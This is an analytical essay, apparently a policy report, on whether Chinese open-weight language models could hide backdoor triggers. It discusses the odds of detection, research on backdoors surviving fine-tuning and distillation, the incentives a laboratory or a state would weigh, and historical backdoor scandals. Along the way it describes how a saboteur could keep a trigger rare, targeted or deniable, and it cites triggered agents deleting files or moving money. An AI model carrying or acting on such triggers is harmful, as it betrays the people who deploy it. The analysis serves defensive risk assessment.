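Wide use makes it risky to plant a trigger that many people would set off, but it gives little protection against one aimed at a few victims. Chinese models also get less scrutiny than their number of users suggests. The big cloud providers do little public testing of them, and none reports having searched any of the largest ones for a hidden trigger. Users who fine-tune a model may weaken or erase a backdoor, but they would not learn that it had been there.

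### The case for safety in numbers

The argument comes from open-source software, where programmers publish their code for anyone to read. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, trace it to the "many-eyes principle", which holds that with enough independent reviewers, every bug will be easy for somebody to spot. The companies that signed July's open letter applied this idea to AI, writing that openness lets many researchers find and fix weaknesses. Amazon did so in 2025 when it added Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to its cloud service, comparing an open-weight model to a soup base and telling customers they could "review the recipe".

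Someone who downloads Qwen3 gets the finished model but not its training data, which the developers keep secret. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that weights alone "cannot reveal anything to their creators". Willison replies that as long as the training data is secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes.

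A better version of the argument is that the risk of later discovery deters laboratories from planting triggers. Remler points out in Just Security that a laboratory cannot recall copies of a model once it has published it. Anyone who keeps a copy keeps the evidence, and the file's hash ties that copy to the official release. A trigger planted in 2026 would have to evade today's detection methods and any that researchers invent while people still care about the model. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent each year, it would be about 40 percent over ten years.

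Zingg and colleagues acknowledge the argument that even a slightly higher risk of detection could discourage a dishonest developer, but they warn that unwarranted trust in openness gives a false sense of security. The passage of time also puts the laboratory at less risk than the 40 percent figure suggests, because interest in a model fades when better ones appear, and a spy may have what he wanted within the first year.

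### How likely users are to stumble on a trigger

Suppose users send a model N prompts and a share q of them contain the trigger. Each time the backdoor fires, somebody notices with probability r. The chance that at least one person notices is about

1 − e^(−Nqr)

For example, if users send a billion prompts and one in ten million contains the trigger, the backdoor fires about 100 times. If users have a 1 percent chance of noticing each firing, the chance that they notice at least one is 63 percent. If only one prompt in ten billion contains the trigger, that chance falls to 0.1 percent.

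The table gives results for a billion prompts. The last column assumes a much lower chance that someone notices, which might be realistic for a subtle flaw in a long program.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Expected firings | Chance someone notices if r = 1% | Chance someone notices if r = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 63% | 1% |
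| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

With one trigger in ten billion prompts, the backdoor would probably not fire at all, so the crowd would notice nothing but the saboteur would have no victims. The risk of discovery depends on the number of firings, so a saboteur cannot hide from the crowd without giving up targets. A saboteur willing to accept a 5 percent risk of discovery could let the backdoor fire about five times if r is 1 percent, or about 500 times if r is 0.01 percent.

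This is a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to steal files from thousands of companies. It matters much less to a spy, because a single success inside the right ministry or power company could justify the effort. A spy who can get an email or a web page in front of the model also controls when the trigger appears, so ordinary users may never see it. A backdoor triggered by a date would stay inactive until that day and then activate for everyone at once, so users would find it quickly but too late to prevent the attack.

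The hardest number to estimate is r, because someone has to see the misbehaviour, suspect the model and tell others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models in which a short phrase makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. Without the phrase, the models answer about 88 percent of test questions correctly, the same as before the backdoor was added. Since they already get about one question in eight wrong, a user who saw a triggered error would probably take it for an ordinary one.

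The Qwen upload attempt gives a rough idea of how long odd behaviour can go unreported. Cohere found the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 and published its finding nine weeks after the model appeared on Hugging Face. If agents worldwide made 10 million calls a week in that time, as many as 900 attempts could have occurred before the first public report, which would put r at around 0.1 percent. Nobody knows the real number of calls, and one incident cannot establish a rate. The incident also partly supports the skeptics, because an outside company caught a very rare behaviour in a Chinese model, and others could then examine it.

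The formula counts each firing as a separate chance of discovery, which is wrong for a targeted trigger. If every firing happens at one company, staff who miss the first will probably miss the rest. But a company that tests the model on its own documents is more likely than anyone else to set off a trigger based on its own name.

A badly made backdoor can also fire without its trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested for this in small models that had learned to write a planted computer command. After the later stages of training, none of the models wrote the command in response to ordinary requests. But when given prompts with the trigger removed, some models still wrote it in up to 0.06 percent of samples. At that rate, a million such prompts could produce 600 misfires, and if each had a 1 percent chance of being noticed, the chance of discovery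 would be more than 99 percent. A careful saboteur would look for misfires before release, but could not try every prompt that users might send.

### The xz Utils backdoor

The most famous recent success of the many-eyes principle came in 2024 and depended heavily on luck. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer, then slipped a backdoor into a version released in February 2024. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers.

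Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the performance of a database when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

Skeptics can reasonably take comfort that the attacker worked for years and lost almost all of that work within weeks, because an outsider could take the program apart and show everyone what was in it. But no reviewer had caught the backdoor before release. The attacker had hidden it in files that looked like test data, and had put the script that activated it only in the release package, not in the public code that most reviewers would read. Freund might not have investigated if the backdoor had run a little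 faster.

A backdoor in a language model would not cause that kind of delay, because the model does essentially the same amount of calculation for each token whether or not the trigger is present. Freund could also trace the delay through the program to its cause, but a user who sees a model misbehave once cannot trace the misbehavior that way.

### Why weights are harder to check than code

Programmers write source code for other people to read. Each instruction has a meaning, so a reviewer can compare what the code does with what it is supposed to do. A reviewer can often also rebuild the program from the published code and check that the result matches the version people download.

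Individual weights have no such meaning. An engineer can open the file and read every number, but nobody can tell from a value of 0.0173 what the model will do when a company's name appears in its input. To inspect weights, engineers have to experiment on them by running the model, measuring its internal activity or changing some numbers to see what happens. Such experiments can reveal unannounced behaviour, as the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama did, but engineers have to search for it and may not find it.

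Zingg and colleagues argue that publishing the training data and code as well would help less than one might expect. The data is too vast to inspect in depth, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Training the same model twice on the same data does not produce the same weights, so an outsider cannot check a model by rebuilding it and comparing, and few organisations could afford to try. Researchers have developed ways to prove that a particular training process produced a model, but these have worked only on models with about a billion weights. The major Chinese developers do not publish their training data, so their customers have even less to check.

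Zingg and colleagues add that even if someone found a backdoor, it would be hard to prove that the developer had planted it, rather than an outsider who poisoned the data. This weakens the deterrent, though a laboratory could still lose customers even if nobody could trace the backdoor to it.

Models are also harder to repair. Linux users could deal with the xz backdoor by going back to an earlier version, but quick fixes to a model, such as further safety training, often don't last, and a reliable repair may require retraining it.

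### What the cloud providers check

Cloud providers have the best opportunity to look for hidden triggers because they run Chinese models for many businesses. In 2025, Amazon announced that thousands of customers had deployed DeepSeek-R1 models on its service since late January.

Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly against its own standards, but has not evaluated the others it offers. The unevaluated models include Anthropic's, so the distinction is not a judgement on Chinese developers. According to Microsoft, partners and the community supply the vast majority of the more than 1,900 models in its catalogue, and the providers typically validate these models themselves.

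Microsoft's catalogue shows that Remler was slightly too harsh in August when he counted DeepSeek-R1 as the only Chinese model a major provider claimed to have tested. Microsoft sells at least two newer Chinese models directly. The page for one, Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), states that Microsoft and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models", with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The page for the other, Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), warns that the model is more likely than usual to reproduce protected material, but under "safety evaluations" it states only that the provider has not supplied the information.

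Microsoft has not evaluated Kimi K3, the model that set off the summer's debate. As TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains, Microsoft's customers get the model through another company, Fireworks AI, and Microsoft's documentation lists Fireworks among the sources of models it has not evaluated. A customer who finds Kimi K3 in Microsoft's catalogue could easily assume that Microsoft has evaluated it.

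A model can be evaluated without anyone looking for a hidden trigger. Microsoft wrote in its January 2025 announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, that R1 had gone through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" and extensive security reviews, but it did not mention hidden triggers. The tests Microsoft offers customers cover hateful, sexual and violent content, jailbreaks and copyright, and a model with a dormant backdoor could pass all of them.

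Amazon's and Google's pages for the Chinese models they offer support Remler's account of both companies. When Amazon added DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, it strongly recommended that customers use its content filters and evaluate the model themselves, but did not claim to have tested the model. It stressed encryption and access controls, which protect a customer's data but do nothing about behaviour built into the weights. Amazon has kept adding Chinese models since. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) lists six models from five Chinese developers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

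Google Cloud also serves Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. According to Google Cloud's guide to its catalogue, the company scans the files of featured partners' models to make sure they are authentic, and relies on Hugging Face's malware scans for models from that site. The "thorough testing" described in the guide covers Google's own software for running and tuning models. These checks are useful against a tampered copy, but they would not find a trigger in the original weights.

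The providers may have run unpublished tests, but judging by what they have published, they leave much of the checking to customers. Many of those customers probably chose a large provider to avoid doing that checking themselves. So a thousand companies can use the same model without any of them having looked for a backdoor.

Government scrutiny has also been limited. Remler counts only five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, and writes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute. He also says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Even if the delay had nothing to do with a backdoor, it is a reason not to treat official silence about backdoors as strong evidence that there are none.

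### Whether unwanted behaviour survives distillation

Skeptics also argue that a saboteur can't rely on a trigger once thousands of companies have modified the model. The San Francisco company CTGT provided some evidence for this in July 2026 by testing whether censorship passes from a Chinese model to an American one. As Albergotti reported, CTGT used the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a new model for financial work. The company's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gave more detail in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, which he posted online as cgorlla.

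The models that learned from DeepSeek were versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, it paired the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to China's worst famine, with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched human scores on a sample of 96 answers.

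On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by about 45 points. Every model that had learned from it scored within one point of the original GPT-OSS, so the censorship did not carry over.

Critics replied that this was obvious, because CTGT's training data was about finance and contained nothing politically sensitive. One compared it to training a model on forestry and then checking it for censorship. Gorlla answered that CTGT wanted to see whether censorship could spread through unrelated data.

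A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a model with a preference for owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. This worked when the two models came from the same family. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS come from different families, so Gorlla expected no transfer, and plans to repeat the test by training one Chinese model on another's outputs.

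Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, set out to measure the same effect for harmful behaviour. They altered a Llama and a Qwen model to different degrees and trained new models only on harmless outputs from them. They start from the premise that distillation meant to pass on good behaviour may also pass on bad behaviour, so CTGT's result should not be generalised to every pair of models.

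CTGT tested only one Chinese model, and for censorship rather than a hidden trigger, but its result is mildly reassuring about triggers. If none of the financial questions contains the trigger, DeepSeek's answers will not show the harmful behaviour, and a model from another family trained on those answers has little chance to learn it. This does not apply to a company that fine-tunes Qwen or Kimi directly, because its model starts from the original weights.

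### Whether triggers survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often damages a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that backdoors planted with representative methods lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, though a saboteur who plans for fine-tuning can make a backdoor last longer.

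The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted backdoors in an agent built on a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. A trigger such as a place name or a particular language made the agent delete files, change a password or transfer money. The backdoors fired almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

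The researchers then acted as a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. They planted a second, known backdoor on top of the first to try to overwrite it. Across 115 experiments, this erased the original about 56 percent of the time. The original survived fully in about 15 percent of experiments and in a weaker form in 10 percent. In the remaining 19 percent, the secret trigger set off the defender's planted action instead of the attacker's.

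Next they trained the model to ignore the known trigger. This usually disabled the original backdoor as well, cutting its success rate to below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. But traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even where the harmful behaviour had gone. When the team planted up to four backdoors together, the first step erased each only about 36 percent of the time, so a saboteur could improve the odds of one surviving by planting several.

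Few businesses fine-tune a model to remove a backdoor, as Huang and colleagues did. A bank might train Qwen on its customer letters to get better letters, and that training might do less damage to a backdoor, or none. An 8-billion-weight model is also far smaller than Kimi K3, and *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models.

If ordinary fine-tuning left 15 percent of backdoors fully working, a spy targeting one company that had fine-tuned the model would probably fail. But a criminal willing to attack any of a thousand such companies could still expect about 150 to be vulnerable. Fine-tuning would not protect companies that use the original weights unchanged, including those that rent the model from a cloud provider.

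Fine-tuning also does little to expose a backdoor. A company that fine-tunes a model checks whether it has improved at the company's own tasks. If the training happens to erase a trigger, the company has no way of knowing, so nobody warns the other users. A laboratory that planted a trigger would therefore have more reason to worry about fine-tuning erasing it than exposing it.

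## Would discovery ruin the laboratory that planted it?

A Chinese laboratory caught planting a trigger would probably lose much of its foreign business, but most companies in comparable scandals have survived. Fear of exposure gives a laboratory a good reason not to plant one on its own initiative. It is a weaker deterrent to an intelligence service that could order the laboratory to plant one and let it take the blame.

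### Where the argument comes from

The clearest statements of the argument come from companies accused of hiding backdoors in other products. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the BBC in February 2019 that the company would not risk disgusting customers around the world by installing backdoors, and that he would shut it down if it ever spied. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia's representatives on 31 July 2025 over possible backdoors in its chips, as reported by Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media. Nvidia's security chief made a similar argument in reply, saying that hidden controls would damage trust in American technology. These assurances did not persuade officials in Washington about Huawei or in Beijing about Nvidia.

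Skeptics of backdoor fears more often give technical reasons. In an August 2026 article republished by KrASIA, Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, said that a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that it is hard to make current models retain triggers reliably. However, the triggers that Huang and colleagues planted in an agent in laboratory tests fired almost every time. If a laboratory could plant a working trigger, its reasons for not doing so matter a good deal.

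*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, as saying that it is "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Many foreign customers would not send their data to a Chinese company, but they will run its model on their own machines. A proven backdoor trigger would remove their main reason for feeling safe doing so.

### What the laboratories have to lose

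MiniMax depends on foreign customers more than most Chinese laboratories do. In the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing, it reported that more than 70 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. Z.ai listed there the same week. If someone proved that either company had planted a backdoor, investors could sell their shares within minutes, and they might sue if the directors had known.

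Alibaba is much larger and depends less on its models. In its accounts for the year to March 2025, the cloud division brought in 118 billion yuan of the group's 996 billion yuan in revenue, about 12 percent. Alibaba gives most Qwen models away, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that their users might bring more business to Chinese cloud services. A scandal could also hurt Alibaba's online shops abroad, which brought in about 132 billion yuan that year.

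Webster points out that a popular open release helps start-ups attract investors and talented staff. Start-ups are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model, and an open release lets others provide the computing power. The licence for Kimi K2 shows how much Moonshot values its name. Companies could use the model for free, but had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

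Use of Chinese open-weight models has grown quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the site in the year to March 2026, and that more than 113,000 models derive from Qwen. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) lists some of the American products that use Chinese models. Cursor's coding model and a legal model from Harvey build on Kimi, while Thomson Reuters and Airbnb use Qwen models.

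Some customers avoided Chinese models from the start. Willison (2025) relayed Nathan Lambert's observation that many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because they are Chinese. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but the company still listed its shares a year later. Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 in July 2026 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI models. Uren explains that the safeguards on leading American models had blocked the work, and that running GLM 5.2 on its own hardware let Hugging Face keep the evidence private.

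Discovery would also hurt the Chinese government. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and share AI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) adds that he promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. If a trigger were found in one Chinese model, governments in those regions would become suspicious of all the others.

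### When planting a trigger would pay

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Planting a trigger pays only if

G > c × b × L

where G is the expected gain, c is the chance that someone discovers the trigger, b is the chance that customers and governments then blame the laboratory, and L is what the laboratory would lose as a result. L includes only additional losses, because a laboratory cannot lose a customer who had already ruled out Chinese models.

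Suppose L is $1 billion. The table shows the expected loss for several values of c and b, which are illustrations rather than estimates. The previous section gave reasons why c might be as low as 5 percent for a trigger aimed at a few victims, or as high as 40 percent if researchers kept examining the model for ten years.

| Chance of discovery (c) | Chance of blame (b) | Expected loss (c × b × L) |
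|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | $10 million |
| 5% | 80% | $40 million |
| 40% | 20% | $80 million |
| 40% | 80% | $320 million |

A laboratory acting alone would need a large gain to justify risking even the smaller losses. It could steal a competitor's code, but it would be risking the company on a crime that leaves evidence on thousands of other people's machines. Most founders would refuse that risk even if the average outcome looked slightly favourable, because they could not take it enough times for the average to matter.

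A laboratory's expected losses might not deter Beijing if it considered a trigger about as useful as one US intelligence programme. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency (NSA) budgeted about $250 million in 2013 for that programme, which included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. Only the largest figure in the table exceeds that.

### What a trigger offers a spy

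How much a spy gains from a trigger depends on what other methods are available. In 2024, US officials disclosed that the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. American and allied agencies reported the following year that the hackers had succeeded using publicly known flaws and that nobody had seen them use an unknown one. A state that can read a telephone company's traffic this way has less need to plant a backdoor in a language model.

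Hardware is another option. A Hoover Institution reading list includes a Tom's Hardware report from August 2026 on surveillance implants that researchers found in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide. Software flaws are also for sale. In 2023 a Russian broker offered up to $20 million for a set of flaws that would let a buyer take over an iPhone or Android phone. If a set at that price gave a spy the same access as a trigger, the trigger would be worth at most $20 million to the spy.

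A trigger hidden in a model's weights could still reach places that other methods don't. It could put a weakness into new software before anyone installed it, even in a network with no Chinese equipment, and the usual security updates would not remove the trigger. AI is also making ordinary flaws easier to find and repair. According to Uren's newsletter, the developers of the Linux kernel disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July 2026, probably found with AI tools. If that work eventually leaves spies with fewer flaws to exploit, a trigger could become more useful to them.

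But the planter has little control over whether the trigger works on a particular victim. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a ministry uses the model and a 50 percent chance that it still runs the affected version when the spy needs it. Suppose also that the trigger reaches the model half the time, that the model has the access it needs half the time, and that the backdoor fires in 80 percent of such cases. The overall chance of success is

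0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.03

or 3 percent. A spy who would be happy with any of 100 such targets could expect about three successes, but would also create more opportunities for discovery. A trigger therefore suits a spy with a long list of acceptable victims better than one who needs access to a particular ministry next Tuesday.

A planted trigger could also hurt China. Chinese banks, hospitals and government offices run the same published weights, so a foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger could use it against them. A laboratory could plant the trigger only in the version it publishes abroad, but anyone could then compare the two sets of weights, and investigators would have the clean version that most detection methods need.

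### If the state gives the order

The reputational argument assumes that the laboratory decides whether to plant a backdoor. If the state decides, the laboratory bears most of the commercial loss while an intelligence agency receives the gain. If officials cared only a tenth as much about the laboratory's foreign business as its owners do, they would count the largest expected loss in the table as $32 million instead of $320 million.

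Fedasiuk and others rest much of this concern on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", in China Law Translate's translation. They must also keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request the help they need, and Article 8 requires them to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. None of these articles mentions backdoors.

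Fedasiuk leaves out the words "in accordance with law" when he quotes the duty to cooperate, and lawyers disagree about how much those words limit the duty. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the authorities order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in March 2019 that the government had never asked companies to spy and never would.

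Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that Zhong Lun had addressed the wrong question. In his view, the right question is whether anything would stop the government from getting its way in practice, and a Chinese company could not count on the courts for protection. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who founded China Law Translate, thinks foreign critics read too much into Article 7. He also argues that the wording makes little difference, because the state has other ways to pressure companies.

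Clarke and Daum make the stronger argument. The law is weak evidence that Beijing would order a laboratory to plant a trigger, but a laboratory that received such an order would have little hope of refusing it, and the secrecy clause would discourage it from warning its customers.

The state has different reasons for restraint because, unlike any single laboratory, it would have to consider the damage discovery would do to every Chinese model developer. Webster adds that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights altogether, and takes the release of Kimi K3 as a sign that officials did not consider it an unacceptable risk. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought tighter rules might be coming, but Beijing has so far let the releases continue, presumably because it values the influence they bring.

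An intelligence agency might not share that view of the national interest. It would get the credit for secrets it obtained, while diplomats and technology companies would deal with the consequences of exposure. The decision to plant a backdoor would depend largely on whether the agency needed approval from leaders who also cared about AI exports, and outsiders know very little about how Beijing would make it.

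### Planting without the laboratory's knowledge

The risk to a laboratory's reputation would not deter an employee who plants a trigger for money or for a foreign government, because the employee does not bear the laboratory's losses. The same is true of an outsider, who might need to slip only a few hundred poisoned documents into the training data.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its AI models, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan in damages. The company did not accuse the intern of planting a backdoor, but the case shows that one intern at a large Chinese developer could disrupt a training run against the company's wishes.

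A laboratory that expects to lose customers over any trigger in its models has good reason to check its data and restrict who can change a training run. But if it discovers a trigger after release, the same fear gives it a reason to hide the problem. It could fix the next version without telling anyone, while people who had downloaded the old version went on using it.

### Flaws that a company can deny

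A laboratory that fears blame can plant a flaw that looks like an accident. For example, the weaker code that some Chinese models write for American customers has more than one plausible explanation.

The upload attempt by Alibaba's Qwen shows how difficult it is to assign blame. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published its raw records and a script to repeat the test. Bot Mutiny, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says that someone who began as a skeptic and then went through the records found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

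Politics would also affect who believed an accusation. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, September 2026), published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described American doubts about these models as an attempt to spread fear and uncertainty. An accused laboratory could expect similar support at home even if the evidence against it were good. Customers in neutral countries might see the accusation as a commercial dispute, especially if it came from a competitor such as Cohere.

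A saboteur can lower the chance of blame, b, by planting a flaw that looks like a mistake, but usually has to accept a smaller gain, G, as well. An ordinary-looking flaw, such as a missing login check, is open to any criminal or rival intelligence service that finds it. A backdoor that responds only to a secret key is more useful because it keeps everyone else out, but the key makes it hard to explain as a mistake.

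Businesses also do not need proof of intent before they switch to another model. A bank may switch even if it cannot tell whether a flaw was sabotage or carelessness.

### Saving a backdoor for a crisis

Reputation would matter less in a war over Taiwan. Western countries would probably cut off much of their trade with China anyway, so a laboratory would have little foreign business left to lose. A state could plant a trigger in peacetime and leave it unused until the fighting began.

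American agencies believe that Chinese hackers have already made such preparations by other means. In February 2024 they reported that a group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied involvement. If the agencies are right, some part of the Chinese state is willing to risk exposure in peacetime to gain an advantage in war.

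A language model is a poor place to keep a backdoor for use in a crisis because users replace models so often. If half the users of a model moved to a newer one every six months, only one in sixteen would still be using it after two years. The laboratory would have to plant a backdoor in each new release and risk discovery each time. If the risk were 5 percent per release, the chance of at least one discovery over five releases would be about 23 percent. A laboratory caught before the crisis would suffer the full peacetime loss without ever having used the backdoor in wartime.

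A lawyer quoted by KrASIA raised the possibility that China could also encourage other countries to rely on its open models and later use that reliance against them, much as it has done with rare earths. This would not require a trigger. But withholding new models would work more slowly than withholding minerals, because customers could keep running the versions they already had.

### What exposure cost other companies

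#### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments during the twentieth century. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged some of its machines so that the two agencies could read the messages.

The company survived its customers' suspicion. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. After his case and further allegations reached the press in the mid-1990s, several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts. But Iran resumed buying almost immediately, according to the CIA's history of the operation, which the Washington Post obtained.

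The Post and its German and Swiss partners published the full story in February 2020. By then the Germans had sold their stake, and the CIA had sold the company's assets in 2018. The Swiss government had already suspended export licences for the firm that bought the international business, and that firm later cut most of its Swiss jobs. So exposure almost ruined the buyer, but only after the spies had used the machines for nearly fifty years and sold the business.

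#### RSA and Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006, the US standards agency approved a method for generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG. A year later, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that it could contain a backdoor. The method uses two fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number relating the two. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an attacker could predict the generator's later output.

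The American security company RSA had made this method the default in one of its products. In September 2013, after press reports based on the Snowden documents linked the method to the NSA, RSA told customers to stop using it. That December, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make the method the default. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken a product.

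The scandal may have damaged RSA, but it did not ruin the company. RSA's annual conference drew a record crowd in 2014 even though several speakers boycotted it. EMC bought RSA for about $2.1 billion in 2006, and Dell, which later acquired EMC, agreed to sell RSA for almost the same price in 2020. That is a poor return over fourteen years, though the scandal is only one of many possible reasons for it.

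#### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in the software for some of its firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator. Another let an attacker decrypt private connections.

The second change also shows how one party's backdoor can become another's. Juniper's software already used Dual_EC_DRBG with the company's own constant. In 2012 an intruder replaced that constant with one that would have let whoever chose it read the traffic. Nobody noticed for more than three years. A state that planted a trigger in an AI model would face a similar danger if someone else learned how to use it.

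Juniper's revenue rose from $4.86 billion in 2015 to $4.99 billion in 2016, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought the company in 2025 for about $14 billion. Juniper had found the code itself and could present itself as the victim. Its customers would also have needed time and money to replace their firewalls.

#### Pinduoduo's shopping app

The Chinese online retailer Pinduoduo is the closest of these cases to a laboratory acting for its own benefit. In March 2023 Google suspended the company's app from its store after security researchers found malicious code in versions distributed outside the store. The code exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data about users and make the app hard to remove. Pinduoduo denied that its app was malicious.

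Employees told CNN that the company had set up a team of about 100 people in 2020 to look for such flaws and turn them into profit. CNN also reported that the team first targeted people in rural areas and small towns, and avoided Beijing and Shanghai, to reduce the risk of exposure. The company had apparently weighed the chance of discovery against the gain.

The parent company's revenue rose by about 90 percent in 2023, to 248 billion yuan, and in late November its market value briefly passed Alibaba's. Most of the Chinese app's users were shoppers in China who wanted low prices, and many probably never heard about the malicious code. Corporate customers in Europe or the United States would be much less forgiving of a backdoor trigger in an AI model.

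#### Huawei's network equipment

British inspectors examined Huawei's products for years at a centre the company paid for. In their 2019 report they described poor engineering and hundreds of vulnerabilities, and they could not be sure the source code they inspected matched the software running in British networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. This differs from Remler's claim that American and allied regulators found extensive evidence of backdoors. American officials did tell the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter networks through systems built for police wiretaps, but they published no technical proof, and Huawei denied it.

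Britain excluded Huawei anyway. In July 2020, after new American restrictions on the company's chip supply, the government banned purchases of its 5G equipment from the end of that year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, largely because it could no longer obtain advanced chips and had sold its Honor phone business. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, mainly through sales in China.

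### What this means for a Chinese laboratory

These precedents don't support the claim that discovery reliably ruins a company. RSA, Juniper and Pinduoduo all stayed in business, and Huawei suffered more than any of them even though nobody had published proof against it. The precedents also leave out every backdoor that nobody has discovered, so they probably make planting one look riskier than it has been.

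An AI laboratory could lose customers faster than most of these companies, because a software company can often switch to another model in days, while replacing a country's telephone equipment takes years. A working trigger in official weights would also be easy to demonstrate, because anyone with a copy could check it. Chinese laboratories would get less benefit of the doubt abroad than Juniper did. If researchers published a trigger that clearly served Chinese intelligence, the laboratory would probably lose most of its large Western customers within months.

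A laboratory might survive discovery. Alibaba has a huge domestic business, and Chinese customers helped Huawei recover. MiniMax would be in much greater danger because it earns most of its revenue abroad. If the flaw could have been an accident, a laboratory might suffer little more than a few weeks of bad press, as the Qwen upload attempt suggests.

Governments can also weaken the deterrent by excluding companies before anyone has found a trigger. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, including other companies' products built on its models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the department's warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Most of the risks the department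 listed concerned data sent to China and flaws in DeepSeek's phone app.

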